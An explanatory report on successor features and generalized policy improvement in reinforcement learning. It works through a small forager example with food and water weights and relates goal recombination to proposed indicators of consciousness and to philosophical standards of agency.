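# Successor features and generalized policy improvement: can an agent recombine learned goals in new situations?

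## Goals, rewards and policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Suppose an agent has learned to seek food and, separately, to seek water. What can it do, without further training, when it needs both in a proportion it has never encountered?

Two methods together give a partial answer to whether an agent can recombine learned goals in new situations. *Successor features* are estimates of how much food, water or anything else of interest a learned behaviour will bring about. *Generalized policy improvement* is a rule for using these estimates to choose actions when the agent's needs change. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined the two. The answer also matters outside engineering because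 one proposed indicator of consciousness includes flexible responsiveness to competing goals.

### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model an agent and its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. At every step the agent is in some *state*, such as a place on a map, and takes an *action*. The environment moves it to a next state and delivers a *reward*, a single number. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state.

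The reward is a single number, so it has to reflect everything the agent is supposed to achieve. A designer who wants a robot to collect empty cans and keep its battery charged must decide how many cans a flat battery cancels out. In one textbook version of this problem, each can adds 1 to the reward and each rescue after the battery runs flat subtracts 3, so a rescue cancels out three cans. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore trade one goal off against another, provided their relative weights stay the same.

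The agent tries to maximize its expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives on the next step, 9 if it arrives one step later, and 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a finite total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

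The rest of this report relies mainly on the *action value*, Q^π(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. The first action can be any action, including one that π would never take. Action values therefore give the expected return for departing from the policy once, as well as for following it throughout.

Action values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

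Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states the action might lead to. An action's value is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An agent can use this relation to learn values without a map. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to γ times its estimate for the next state, and moves its old estimate a little towards the sum. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, uses the highest estimate available at the next state, and so approaches the values of an *optimal* policy, one that no other policy beats from any state.

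### Ordinary policy improvement

Once the agent has the values of a policy, it can get a better policy almost for free: in each state, take the action with the highest Q^π. This is the *greedy* policy π′. By a theorem of Richard Bellman's from the 1950s, π′ is never worse than π:

Q^π′(s, a) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and action a.

An agent that acts greedily for one step and then returns to π does at least as well as one that follows π throughout, because π's own choice was among the actions the agent compared. The same argument applies at the next state, so two greedy steps followed by π are at least as good as one. Repeating the argument for every later step gives π′, which is therefore at least as good as π.

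The gain can be large. In one textbook exercise, an agent on a four-by-four grid loses one point per move until it reaches either of two opposite corners, with no discounting. If it moves at random, it loses at least 14 points on average from any other square. If it instead acts greedily on the random policy's values, it takes a shortest path to a corner, which is at most three moves. Usually one round is not enough, and the agent has to keep evaluating and improving its policy. In a finite problem this ends at an optimal policy, because there are finitely many policies and each round gives a strictly better one until the policy is optimal.

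The theorem starts from a single policy and holds for a single reward function. Generalized policy improvement extends it to several policies, and successor features make it much easier to apply again when the reward function changes.

### Why a new reward spoils the old values

Stored action values make it easy for an agent to choose an action, because it only has to look up one number per action and take the largest. But each number already depends on the goal. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a commute. A route to the office has length 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee. If distance counts −1.5 per unit and coffee counts 1 per star, the route is worth (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) = −3, and a conventional value-based agent keeps only this total.

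A route of length 2 with no coffee would also have a value of −3. If the agent has time to spare and distance no longer matters, the first route is worth 3 and the second is worth 0, but the agent cannot work this out if all it has stored is −3 for each route. The café also serves five-star food, but the calculation didn't include food, so an agent that arrives hungry has to start learning again.

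When the reward changes, the agent's stored values are no longer correct for its old policy, and that policy may no longer be the best one. An agent could fix the first problem without fixing the second. It would then have correct values for the old policy but still earn less reward than the best policy would.

One change in reward can also make many stored values wrong. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts stored values with a *model*, an internal copy of the dynamics and rewards that the agent can use to simulate the future. If a spring dries up, an agent with a model changes one entry, while an agent with stored values has to change the value of every action, in every state, from which its path used to lead to the spring. One-step methods such as Q-learning make this correction slowly, first for the last move before the spring, then on a later visit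 for the move before that, and so on backwards.

An agent that has a good model of its environment can plan for any new reward without learning anything more about the world, but planning can take a lot of computation. Value iteration, a standard planning method, needs on the order of |A| × |S|² operations for each pass over the states, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 4 actions and 10,000 states, that is 400 million operations, and one pass is seldom enough. In a complicated environment, the agent may also fail to learn an accurate model.

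The agent could instead learn a separate policy for every set of preferences beforehand. In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) count how many policies this would take if the agent can only want, not want or be indifferent to each nutrient. For m nutrients there are 3^m combinations, which means 9 policies for two nutrients and 59,049 for ten. If preferences can also vary in strength, the number of combinations is infinite.

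The remaining option is to learn something in advance that is smaller than a model and more reusable than a set of values. Researchers now call the general problem *zero-shot* reinforcement learning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict definition, in which the agent trains without information about its later tasks and must then act well on a new reward with no further training and no explicit planning. The agent may still have to find out what the new reward is. In practice, it often does this by fitting a formula to some sample rewards, which is far easier than learning a new behaviour.

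### Reward as a weighted sum

An agent can only recombine goals if its reward has parts. Barreto and colleagues, in the successor-features paper, give it parts by writing the expected reward for a step as

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The *reward features* φ are a list of measured quantities, such as the food and water gained in that step. The *weights* w give how much each quantity counts. The dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. If φ = (food, water) and w = (2, 1), a step that brings 3 units of food and 4 of water gives a reward of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10.

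Their own example is an animal for which food and water become more or less desirable as it gets hungry or thirsty. The food and water stay in the same places, and the same paths lead to them, so only w changes. Another example from the same paper is a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods vary, so new prices correspond to a new w. The idea of treating a shift in preferences as a shift in w goes back to work by Natarajan and Tadepalli in 2005.

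A *task* is one setting of w in an environment whose states, actions and dynamics stay fixed. Seeking only food is the task w = (1, 0), and seeking only water is w = (0, 1). A negative weight marks something to avoid. The overall size of the weights doesn't affect behaviour, because doubling every weight doubles every return and leaves the best action unchanged. For an agent that wants both food and water, a new task therefore means a new ratio between their weights.

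The model is simpler than real hunger in at least one respect. Within a task w is constant, so the agent values the whole future at its present weights, as if eating did not reduce its hunger. The foraging world in *The Option Keyboard* is closer to real hunger. An agent moves around a grid and must keep two nutrients within certain bounds by eating three types of food, which contain the nutrients in different proportions. Each nutrient falls by a fixed amount at every step, so the foods become more or less desirable even if the agent eats nothing. The agent observes its own nutrient levels, and a second learner, which directs the food-seeking skills, picks a new set of weights after each meal. The basic model has no second learner, and the agent gets its weights from outside.

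Any single reward function can be written as a weighted sum, because the reward itself can be the only feature, with weight 1. The form becomes restrictive when the features are fixed and the tasks vary. If φ contains only food and water, no choice of w will reward an agent for keeping warm. Researchers have kept the form despite this restriction. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for agents that train without a given reward and receive their tasks afterwards, with a "task vector" in place of w.

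### The forager

We can follow both methods by hand in a small example. A forager starts at a junction, J, and can go Left, Right or Ahead. Going Ahead takes it to a clearing, C, where it has the same three choices. Every move succeeds, and the trip ends when the forager reaches food or water. The features are φ = (food, water), and γ = 0.9.

| Place | Action | Where it leads | φ = (food, water) |
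|---|---|---|---|
| J | Left | berry patch, end | (10, 0) |
| J | Right | spring, end | (0, 10) |
| J | Ahead | clearing C | (0, 0) |
| C | Left | the same berry patch, end | (10, 0) |
| C | Right | the same spring, end | (0, 10) |
| C | Ahead | oasis, end | (7, 7) |

The forager gains food and water on the move that reaches them. Anything it gains on its first move from J therefore counts in full, and anything it gains on its second move counts at nine tenths of its value.

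The forager has learned a food policy, which goes Left everywhere, and a water policy, which goes Right everywhere. Each is optimal for its own task. If only food counts, for example, no place has more than the berry patch, and the forager can get there in one move from J or C. While learning, the forager also tried the other actions, so it can estimate the value of going Ahead from J and then following the food policy, even though the food policy never goes Ahead.

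The set-up resembles an experiment that Barreto and colleagues describe in the DeepMind article on composing behaviours. Their agent moved on a ten-by-ten grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food. It learned one policy for seeking coffee and one for seeking food, and then had to act under other weightings of the two. The forager's world is small enough that a reader can check every number, though it is also so much smaller than theirs that an agent with a map could plan the best route at once.

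If food and water now count equally, the oasis has a total of 14 units, compared with 10 at either the berry patch or the spring. But the oasis is two moves from the junction, while the other two sites are each one move away, and neither of the forager's policies ever goes to the oasis.

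## What it means for a trade-off to extend to new circumstances

If the forager did walk on to the oasis, that might or might not count as responding flexibly to competing goals, depending on how much flexibility is required. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) left this open in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, where they included such flexibility among fourteen properties that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. They drew most of the properties from neuroscientific theories and assumed, as many but not all philosophers do, that consciousness is a matter of performing the right computations.

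### The agency indicator

An AI system has agency, which they label AE-1, if it learns from feedback and chooses its outputs in order to reach goals, particularly if it does so with "flexible responsiveness to competing goals". In a 2025 version of the list, in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, the indicator is called "minimal agency".

Without the added condition, the definition is easy to meet. A system's outputs have to affect what it encounters next, and it has to learn which outputs bring it closer to a goal. An image classifier doesn't meet the definition, because the label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. A typical reinforcement-learning agent does, and so would the forager if food were its only goal.

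The rider about competing goals is there because handling them might take more than learning. Butlin and colleagues tentatively offer two reasons. An animal that needs food, water and safety may require a centralised architecture, which brings together information about all of them before the animal acts. It also has to compare things as different as a drink and a meal, which may require a *common currency*, a single scale for measuring their worth. Some scientists and philosophers have suggested that conscious pleasure and displeasure are this scale. If they are right, an animal that trades off one need against another is probably feeling something.

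That is a lot of reasoning for one indicator to depend on. The can-collecting robot already has a common scale in the plain sense that a rescue cancels the reward for three cans, and its designer simply chose that number. But Butlin and colleagues treat AE-1, like their other indicators, only as raising the probability of consciousness, and they do not endorse the claim that any indicator is necessary.

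Butlin and colleagues give the example of an animal with several homeostatic drives, meaning needs to keep quantities such as body water and temperature near a healthy level, which must set priorities in a way that is "sensitive to shifting circumstances". They do not specify how new the circumstances must be. An animal that has often experienced every proportion of hunger and thirst, and has learned separately what to do in each case, would fit the wording. They are deliberately vague because they think more exact indicators would go well beyond what the scientific theories claim and would have less evidence behind them.

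The reasons for the rider are more helpful than its wording. An animal that has learned a separate response to every mixture of needs never has to compare food with water when it acts. If an animal does well with a mixture it has never met, it can't be using a stored response to that mixture, so it is more likely to be weighing the needs against each other. New mixtures are therefore worth testing, even though an agent could satisfy AE-1 without facing one.

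*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) separates trade-offs from the ability to handle new situations. It assesses systems on 206 indicators under thirteen views of consciousness. On the view that ties consciousness to things feeling good or bad, motivational trade-offs count as evidence. Coping with unfamiliar situations belongs under a general feature called flexibility, which the paper does not list as relevant to that view. The paper also has a separate indicator for adopting a new method when a better one becomes available. A system could therefore do well on trade-offs without being able to cope with unfamiliar situations.

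### Two kinds of flexible value

Butlin and colleagues took the idea of flexible goals from advocates of *unlimited associative learning*, a theory about how consciousness evolved. In associative learning, an animal links a sight, a sound or one of its own actions with a reward or punishment. The theory's advocates hold that an animal that can do this for a practically limitless range of stimuli and actions must have all the machinery consciousness requires. They limit this claim to living organisms. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) allow that engineers might build machines that learn this way without most of that machinery.

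On this theory, values can be flexible in two senses. An animal can acquire new goals, as when a sound that has often come before food becomes worth seeking out, and its values can change with its needs. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, give the example of water, which strongly rewards a dehydrated animal but not a fully hydrated one. Butlin and colleagues see a better case for linking consciousness to values that change with needs, because this is where an animal has to compare one need with another. Even very simple agents can usually acquire new goals or habits.

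For the forager, a change of need is a change in the weights w, but a new goal may be something the features φ don't record.

The theory's advocates define "novel" for stimuli and actions, but not for mixtures of needs. Bronfman and colleagues call a stimulus novel if it triggers no reflex and the animal has no history of reward or punishment with it. Blue flowers with yellow spots would be novel to an animal that shows no aversion to them before learning anything about them. A novel action can be a new sequence of movements that the animal learns as a whole, so that the same movements in another order go unrewarded. The sea slug *Aplysia* fails this test because it can only strengthen or weaken links between stimuli that already set off its reflexes.

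In all these cases, the test is whether the animal can learn about something new, and how it acts before learning doesn't matter. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is nearly the opposite, since the agent has to act well on a new task with no further learning of behaviour.

One part of the theory comes closer to requiring that trade-offs extend to new circumstances. Birch and colleagues require that an animal can quickly change the value it places on things, and they cite experiments on *outcome devaluation*, in which an experimenter makes a familiar reward less attractive and observes how fast the animal adapts. They also say that a flexible value system involves "weighing different needs against each other", and they list decisions in situations of conflict as one of its outward signs. They predict that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives will make "adaptive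 motivational trade-offs". But an animal could fulfil this prediction by responding to combinations of hunger and thirst that it has experienced all its life.

### Five ways for a situation to be new

Neither AE-1 nor the theory behind its rider specifies what counts as "new circumstances", but the forager can illustrate the possibilities. It has trained on food alone, w = (1, 0), and on water alone, w = (0, 1). From the junction, discounting reduces the oasis's 7 units of food and 7 units of water to 6.3 each.

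The forager's needs may fall between the ones it trained on. With w = (1, 1), the oasis is worth 12.6 and each of the nearer sites is worth 10, so the forager should walk on to the oasis. With w = (2, 1), the berry patch is worth 20 and the oasis 18.9, so it should turn left. The best choice switches when food counts about 1.7 times as much as water. To choose correctly, the forager has to respond to the ratio between its needs, not just notice that it has both.

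The forager may also have needs it didn't train on. If it has drunk so much that more water would harm it, w might be (1, −1). The berry patch is then worth 10, the oasis 0 and the spring −10. If the food and water have both gone bad, w = (−1, −1), and every trip ends in a loss. Going left or right immediately loses 10. Walking to the clearing first and then going left or right loses only 9, because a later loss counts for less, and going to the oasis loses 12.6. The forager does best by delaying the loss one move, which neither of its learned policies ever does.

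A third possibility is that no weighted sum of food and water can express the reward. Suppose the forager can only use food and water together, so each step is worth the smaller of the two amounts. The berry patch and the spring are then worth nothing, and the oasis is worth 7 on arrival. A weighted sum gives both the berry patch and the spring 0 only if the weights on food and water are both 0, but then the oasis also gets 0. In this small world, w = (1, 1) would still send the forager to the right place, so an agent can have the wrong reward and behave correctly by luck.

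Something the features don't record may also start to matter. Suppose a hawk begins to hunt over the clearing. The move from the junction to the clearing has features (0, 0), so its reward is 0 whatever the weights are, and no setting of w can make the forager avoid it. Birch and colleagues use a similar case, in which a predator turns up near a source of food, to explain why animals must be able to revise values quickly. They expect the animal to learn the new value, but a forager with fixed features can't represent it.

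Finally, the dynamics may change while the needs stay the same. If a landslide closes the path from the clearing to the oasis, food and water are worth what they were before, so the forager's weights are still correct, but its information about where its actions lead is now wrong. A task was defined by its weights in an environment with fixed dynamics, so the landslide isn't a new task, though an animal would surely experience it as a new circumstance.

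### Interpolation and extrapolation

A new task is *interpolation* if its weights are a non-negative combination of the weights the agent trained on, meaning a sum of the trained sets of weights, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. It is *extrapolation within the span* if no such combination gives the new weights but the reward is still a weighted sum of the features. It is *outside the span* if no weighted sum of the features gives the reward, as in the examples of the hawk and of food and water that are only useful together.

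The multipliers don't have to add up to one, because the overall size of the weights doesn't affect behaviour. Becoming hungrier and thirstier is therefore not a new circumstance for the forager, as long as all its weights grow by the same factor. If the forager also cared about tiredness, and that weight stayed the same while hunger and thirst grew, the proportions would change and a longer walk might become worthwhile. Multiplying the weights by a negative number does change behaviour, because it turns everything the agent sought into something to avoid.

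A trade-off can be an extrapolation even if no weight changes sign. If the forager had trained on w = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), water would never have counted for more than food. Then w = (1, 2) would be an extrapolation, because the only way to build it from the training weights is to double (1, 1) and subtract (1, 0).

Since only proportions matter, we can think of each task as a direction. The forager's two training tasks point along the food axis and the water axis. Interpolation covers the quarter-circle between them, and extrapolation covers the other three quarters. With ten features, each trained separately with a positive weight, interpolation covers 1/1,024 of all directions. Many of the other directions may never come up in practice, but success at interpolation shows only that an agent can handle a small fraction of the tasks its features can represent.

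Extrapolation is not necessarily harder than interpolation. The original forager's food policy already solves the harmful-water task, w = (1, −1), which is extrapolation. The task w = (1, 1) is interpolation, but it requires a route that neither policy takes.

An animal balancing its drives mostly faces changes in their weights. If it has often been hungry and often been thirsty, a new mixture of the two is interpolation. But a drive has a healthy level, and Butlin and colleagues describe rewards that penalise an animal for straying too far from it. An animal that lacks 7 units of food gets less reward from the last 3 units of a 10-unit meal than from the first 7. Its reward is therefore not a weighted sum of food and water, so even the example behind the rider is not entirely inside the span.

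### Stricter standards from philosophy

Philosophers have also asked how freely an agent must be able to recombine what it knows before we credit it with acting for reasons or having concepts.

Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals*, as in the earlier *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), that an animal can act for reasons of its own without having concepts in the full sense. But it must be able to separate its means from its ends and recombine them, either by using a familiar means for a new end or by finding a new means to a familiar end. Taking the known path through the clearing because it now wants both food and water would be a familiar means to a new end. If something blocked the direct way to the berry patch, going round by the clearing would be a new means to a familiar end, though the animal would get one unit less food after discounting. Hurley's standard therefore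 covers changed dynamics as well as changed needs.

Experiments on rats, which Hurley takes from work by Heyes and Dickinson, show that an animal's actions can differ in whether they adjust to a change in what it wants or a change in what works. Rats that had learned to get sugar by pressing a lever came to associate the sugar with nausea. They immediately went less often to the place where it was delivered, but they kept pressing the lever until they had encountered the sugar again. When pressing stopped producing food, they pressed less, but they kept approaching the delivery place even if doing so prevented the food from appearing. Since a rat can be flexible in one respect and rigid in another within a single task, it would be odd to cite animals as a reason to expect instant, all-round flexibility from an artificial agent.

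Recombination of this kind can also be limited to one domain. Hurley imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, and infers that A dominates C, but cannot make the same inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. Hurley calls this an island of practical rationality. Hurley offers it only as a possibility, but any agent with a fixed list of features might have a similar limit, recombining goals well within the list and not at all outside it.

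Hurley adds a second condition, that the agent must be able to make mistakes. A thermostat recombines means and ends in a minimal sense, because it varies its output to reach a target and uses different outputs for different targets. But nothing about its workings distinguishes failing to reach one target from successfully pursuing another. Hurley thinks that more complex control, together with a history such as evolution that gives the system a function, is probably enough to ground this distinction, but admits to having no conclusive argument.

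In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agrees with Hurley that it is important to map the large middle ground between creatures of habit and intentional agents, but doubts that everyday notions such as belief and intention are the right ones to use. If Sterelny is right, listing the changes a system can cope with may be more useful than asking whether it really has reasons.

Butlin and colleagues also considered requiring intentional agency, citing earlier work by Hurley. They left this requirement out of AE-1 because it largely overlaps with another of their indicators, which requires a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions. This is some evidence that they meant AE-1 to require less than Hurley does.

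The most demanding standard is the *generality constraint*, which the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that the spring is cold, and who has the idea of ripeness, must also be able to think that the spring is ripe or that the berries are cold, with some allowance for nonsensical combinations. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, quote the principle and Evans's concession that it may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

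Evans was writing about thoughts, so applying his constraint to weights is only an analogy. Under it, a forager that can treat food as twice as important as water, and can treat water as something to avoid, would have to cope equally well when water is more important and food is the thing to avoid. This would hold whatever the forager's training history, so interpolation alone would not be enough. But Evans requires new combinations only of ideas the thinker already has, so the forager could meet his constraint and still be unable to deal with the hawk. Hurley is otherwise more lenient, but here she requires something Evans doesn't, because a new means to an old end may require the agent to notice that the world has changed.

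Philosophers disagree about how strictly to read Evans's generality constraint. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version and for a weaker one. Clapp and Duhau show that the constraint has no definite content until we specify what counts as being able to have a thought, what having it involves, and which other thoughts must come with it, and how many. The constraint becomes implausible even for people if all of these are answered strictly, and close to trivial if all are answered loosely.

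A definition of extending a trade-off to new circumstances must also specify whether the agent has to act well at once or may learn a little first, whether it has to find the best action or only a better one than before, and which range of weights and rewards it has to handle. Probably no animal could meet the strictest standard, which is to act optimally on every possible reward without any learning. A device with two switches could meet a standard that only requires an agent to do one thing when hungry and another when thirsty.

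## Successor features: what they predict and what they depend on

A forager can revalue an old behaviour only if it has kept some record of what that behaviour leads to. Successor features are such a record, and they grew out of work on a different problem, how agents can generalize from one state to another. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that two states should have similar descriptions if similar states follow them. Dayan's *successor representation* therefore describes a state by how often an agent starting there can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less.

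### Predicting visits

For an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π, the expected discounted number of visits to s′ is

M^π(s, s′) = E[ 1(s₀ = s′) + γ 1(s₁ = s′) + γ² 1(s₂ = s′) + … ]

Here 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the forager goes Ahead from the junction J and Left from the clearing C. It is at J now and at C one step later, so M is 1 for J and 0.9 for C. To value this behaviour, we multiply each M by the reward the forager earns on leaving that place and add the results. If only food counts, it earns 0 on leaving J and 10 on leaving C, so the value is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

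The numbers for all pairs of states fit into one matrix, M. If T holds the one-step probabilities of moving between states under π, then T² holds the two-step probabilities, and M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* contains this formula without discounting, for trips that are certain to end. An agent that doesn't know T can learn M from experience, using the same small corrections it would use to learn values.

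AIhub's *the successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) describes M as a "long-horizon, policy-dependent dynamics model". An agent with an ordinary model predicts one step at a time and must chain many predictions to look far ahead, so small errors build up. M already contains the result of this chaining, but only for one policy. It is also large. An environment with 10,000 states needs 100 million entries per policy, and most of them may concern states where the agent gets no reward.

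### From visits to features

Barreto and colleagues replaced the visits with reward features. The *successor features* ψ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted total of each reward feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ_{t+1} + γφ_{t+2} + γ²φ_{t+3} + … ]

For the forager, ψ is a pair of numbers, the amounts of food and water it can expect. With 10,000 states, four actions and two features, storing ψ takes 80,000 numbers per policy. Dayan's representation is essentially the special case with a separate feature for every possible transition, equal to 1 when the agent makes that transition and 0 otherwise.

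To get from ψ to values, start with the definition of an action value:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + γ²r_{t+3} + … ]

Replace each reward with φ·w:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ_{t+1}·w + γφ_{t+2}·w + γ²φ_{t+3}·w + … ]

Every term now contains the same w, so it can move outside the average:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ_{t+1} + γφ_{t+2} + γ²φ_{t+3} + … ] · w

What remains inside the average is ψ:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

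If the reward is exactly φ·w and ψ is exact, then Q is also exact for any weights, including negative ones, because none of these steps is an approximation. But w can be moved outside the average only because it stays the same throughout a task.

*Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* places successor features between methods that store values and methods that store a model. The agent keeps its knowledge of the environment separate from the reward, as it would with a model, but has little left to compute when it acts, as it would with stored values.

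### Learning ψ

Successor features obey a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ + γψ^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

Each component of this equation is the equation for an ordinary action value. The food component is what the policy would be worth if each unit of food were worth 1 and nothing else counted. Barreto and colleagues point out that any method that learns values can therefore learn ψ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) used neural networks to learn ψ, with a procedure much like Q-learning.

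Suppose the forager is learning the successor features of its food policy and already knows that going Left from C gives (10, 0). It goes Ahead from J, gains nothing and arrives at C. The target for its estimate is its gain plus the discounted prediction at C, which is (0, 0) + 0.9 × (10, 0) = (9, 0). If its estimate for going Ahead from J starts at (0, 0) and moves halfway towards this target on each trip, the estimate will be (4.5, 0) after one trip, (6.75, 0) after two and almost exactly (9, 0) after ten.

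Both components have to follow the same policy, which is easy to get wrong. Q-learning uses the highest estimate at the next state. If the forager did that separately for food and water, it would combine the food from going Left at C with the water from going Right, and would estimate (9, 9) for going Ahead from J, which no behaviour can achieve. Under the food policy, the water component is the water the forager finds while seeking food, which in this case is none.

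### Finding the weights

The agent also needs w, which a designer or user sometimes supplies. Otherwise the agent can estimate it from the rewards it receives, because every step gives it one equation, r = φ·w. Suppose the forager gets a reward of 20 at the berry patch and 21 on reaching the oasis from C. The berry patch has 10 units of food, so food has a weight of 2. The oasis has 7 units of each, so 7 × 2 + 7 × w_water = 21, and water has a weight of 1. If the rewards are noisy, the agent needs more observations and fits w by ordinary linear regression, which minimizes the sum of (r − φ·w)².

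The agent can learn a feature's reward weight only by visiting places where that feature occurs. After a hundred trips to the berry patch, the forager would still know nothing about the reward weight for water. The number of features also matters. In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) gave their agent a separate feature for every combination of square and action on a ten-by-ten grid, 400 in all. It learned its first task more slowly than an agent that learned action values directly, which they attributed to its also having to learn the rewards.

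### Old rewards as new features

An agent needs to know the features φ before it can learn the successor features ψ, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the need for predefined features as one of the method's main limitations. An agent that has already had several tasks can avoid this limitation by using the rewards of those tasks as its features, as Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) found in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*.

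They assume that the old rewards were all weighted sums of some features φ that the agent doesn't know. If the weights of the old tasks are the rows of a matrix W, the old tasks' rewards on any step are r = Wφ. When W has at least as many linearly independent rows as there are features, the multiplication can be undone, so each feature is a weighted sum of the old rewards. Any new reward that is a weighted sum of the features is then also a weighted sum of the old rewards.

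A forager's old tasks were w = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). On each step, the first task's reward is r₁ = food and the second's is r₂ = food + water, so the amount of water is r₂ − r₁. If a new task values water twice as much as food, its reward is food + 2 × water = 2r₂ − r₁. The forager can therefore use (r₁, r₂) as its features and (−1, 2) as its weights, without measuring water separately. Going Left from J earns (10, 10) in old rewards, which is worth −10 + 20 = 10 in the new task. The original features give the same answer, since (10, 0) · (1, 2) = 10.

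With features of this kind, ψ is a table of action values that shows how well each old policy does on each old task. But the agent can't represent differences that its tasks never reflected. If the forager's old tasks had been "food" and "twice as much for food", no combination of them would contain information about water. Barreto and colleagues also accept that an agent with one feature per task may get worse estimates from limited data than one that fits a few features to many tasks.

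### Revaluing the forager's two policies

The forager's two policies have almost the same successor features at J. Going Left or Right ends the trip at once, so the policy it follows afterwards matters only if it goes Ahead, which leaves it another choice.

| First action at J | Policy afterwards | ψ = (food, water) | Value if w = (1, 1) | Value if w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | either | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
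| Right | either | (0, 10) | 10 | −10 |
| Ahead | food | (9, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Ahead | water | (0, 9) | 9 | −9 |

The forager trained on neither of these weightings, yet every value in the table is exact. It can compute each value with one multiplication and one addition per feature, without new experience. It can also put food and water on a single scale and compare 9 units of one with 10 of the other, whatever its current weights are.

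With equal weights, however, the best route from J leads to the oasis and is worth 12.6, which doesn't appear in the table. The table's 9 for going Ahead is the correct value of going Ahead and then following one of the old policies, both of which leave C for somewhere other than the oasis. At C itself, both policies have ψ = (7, 7) for going Ahead, because ψ covers first actions that the policy would never take. A forager at C would therefore know what the oasis is worth. Reaching the oasis from J takes two departures from the old policy in a row, and ψ allows for only one. Revaluation gives correct values for old behaviours, but the agent needs a further rule, generalized policy improvement, to build a new behaviour from them.

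### A different policy needs different successor features

If the forager changes its choice at C from Left to Ahead, its successor features for going Ahead from J change from (9, 0) to (6.3, 6.3), although nothing at J is different. Lehnert and colleagues made the same point with two tasks that differ only in the rewards for two transitions. This difference changes the best action in one state, which changes the successor features of the state before it. They concluded that an agent with a new task can use its old ψ only as a starting point, and must then adjust it to the new best policy.

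In their experiments, starting from an old ψ helped in some cases and failed in others. When they moved the start and the goal by one square at a time, the agent recovered faster if it kept its old ψ than if it started from scratch. When they moved the goal from corner to corner every 100 episodes, an agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for an agent that learned action values. Both agents returned to nearly random exploration after each move. When exploration was instead fixed at 30% random actions, the successor-feature agent learned to reach the first corner but then hit the 200-step limit whenever the goal was elsewhere. It solved the task easily when the goal returned to the first corner.

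This is a good objection to relying on one set of successor features, as their agent did. Barreto and colleagues store a separate set for each of several policies, so the agent doesn't need one behaviour that works for all four corners. But such an agent still has exact predictions only for the policies it has stored, and it must first learn those policies.

### When a path closes

Lehnert and colleagues kept the dynamics fixed, whereas Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, changed them in a simulation of a maze experiment by the psychologist Edward Tolman. Their agent explored a maze at random, learned its successor representation, and then learned to reach a reward by the shortest path. The researchers put a barrier on that path and repeatedly placed the agent beside it, so the agent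 learned that the path was blocked. When returned to the start, the agent still headed for the barrier. It had corrected its predictions for the square next to the barrier but not for the squares leading up to it, and it could only correct those by walking the route again. A planner with a one-step model chooses the detour at once, but the agent with the successor representation could not do this under any setting of its learning parameters.

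The same kind of agent succeeded when only the reward was new. After it had explored the maze, the researchers repeatedly placed it on the square that held the reward, and it could then take the shortest path there from the start. In Hurley's terms, the agent could use familiar means for a new end, though it could not find new means when the end was familiar.

The forager would have the same problem. Suppose it has learned a third policy, which goes Ahead from both J and C, with ψ = (6.3, 6.3) for going Ahead from J. A landslide then turns the path to the oasis into a dead end, and the forager finds this out while at C. It corrects its prediction for C, but at J it still values going Ahead at 12.6 when food and water count equally. The next time, it walks to C, has to choose between the berry patch and the spring, and gets 9 instead of the 10 it could have had. If it had a model, it would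 change one entry in the model and plan again.

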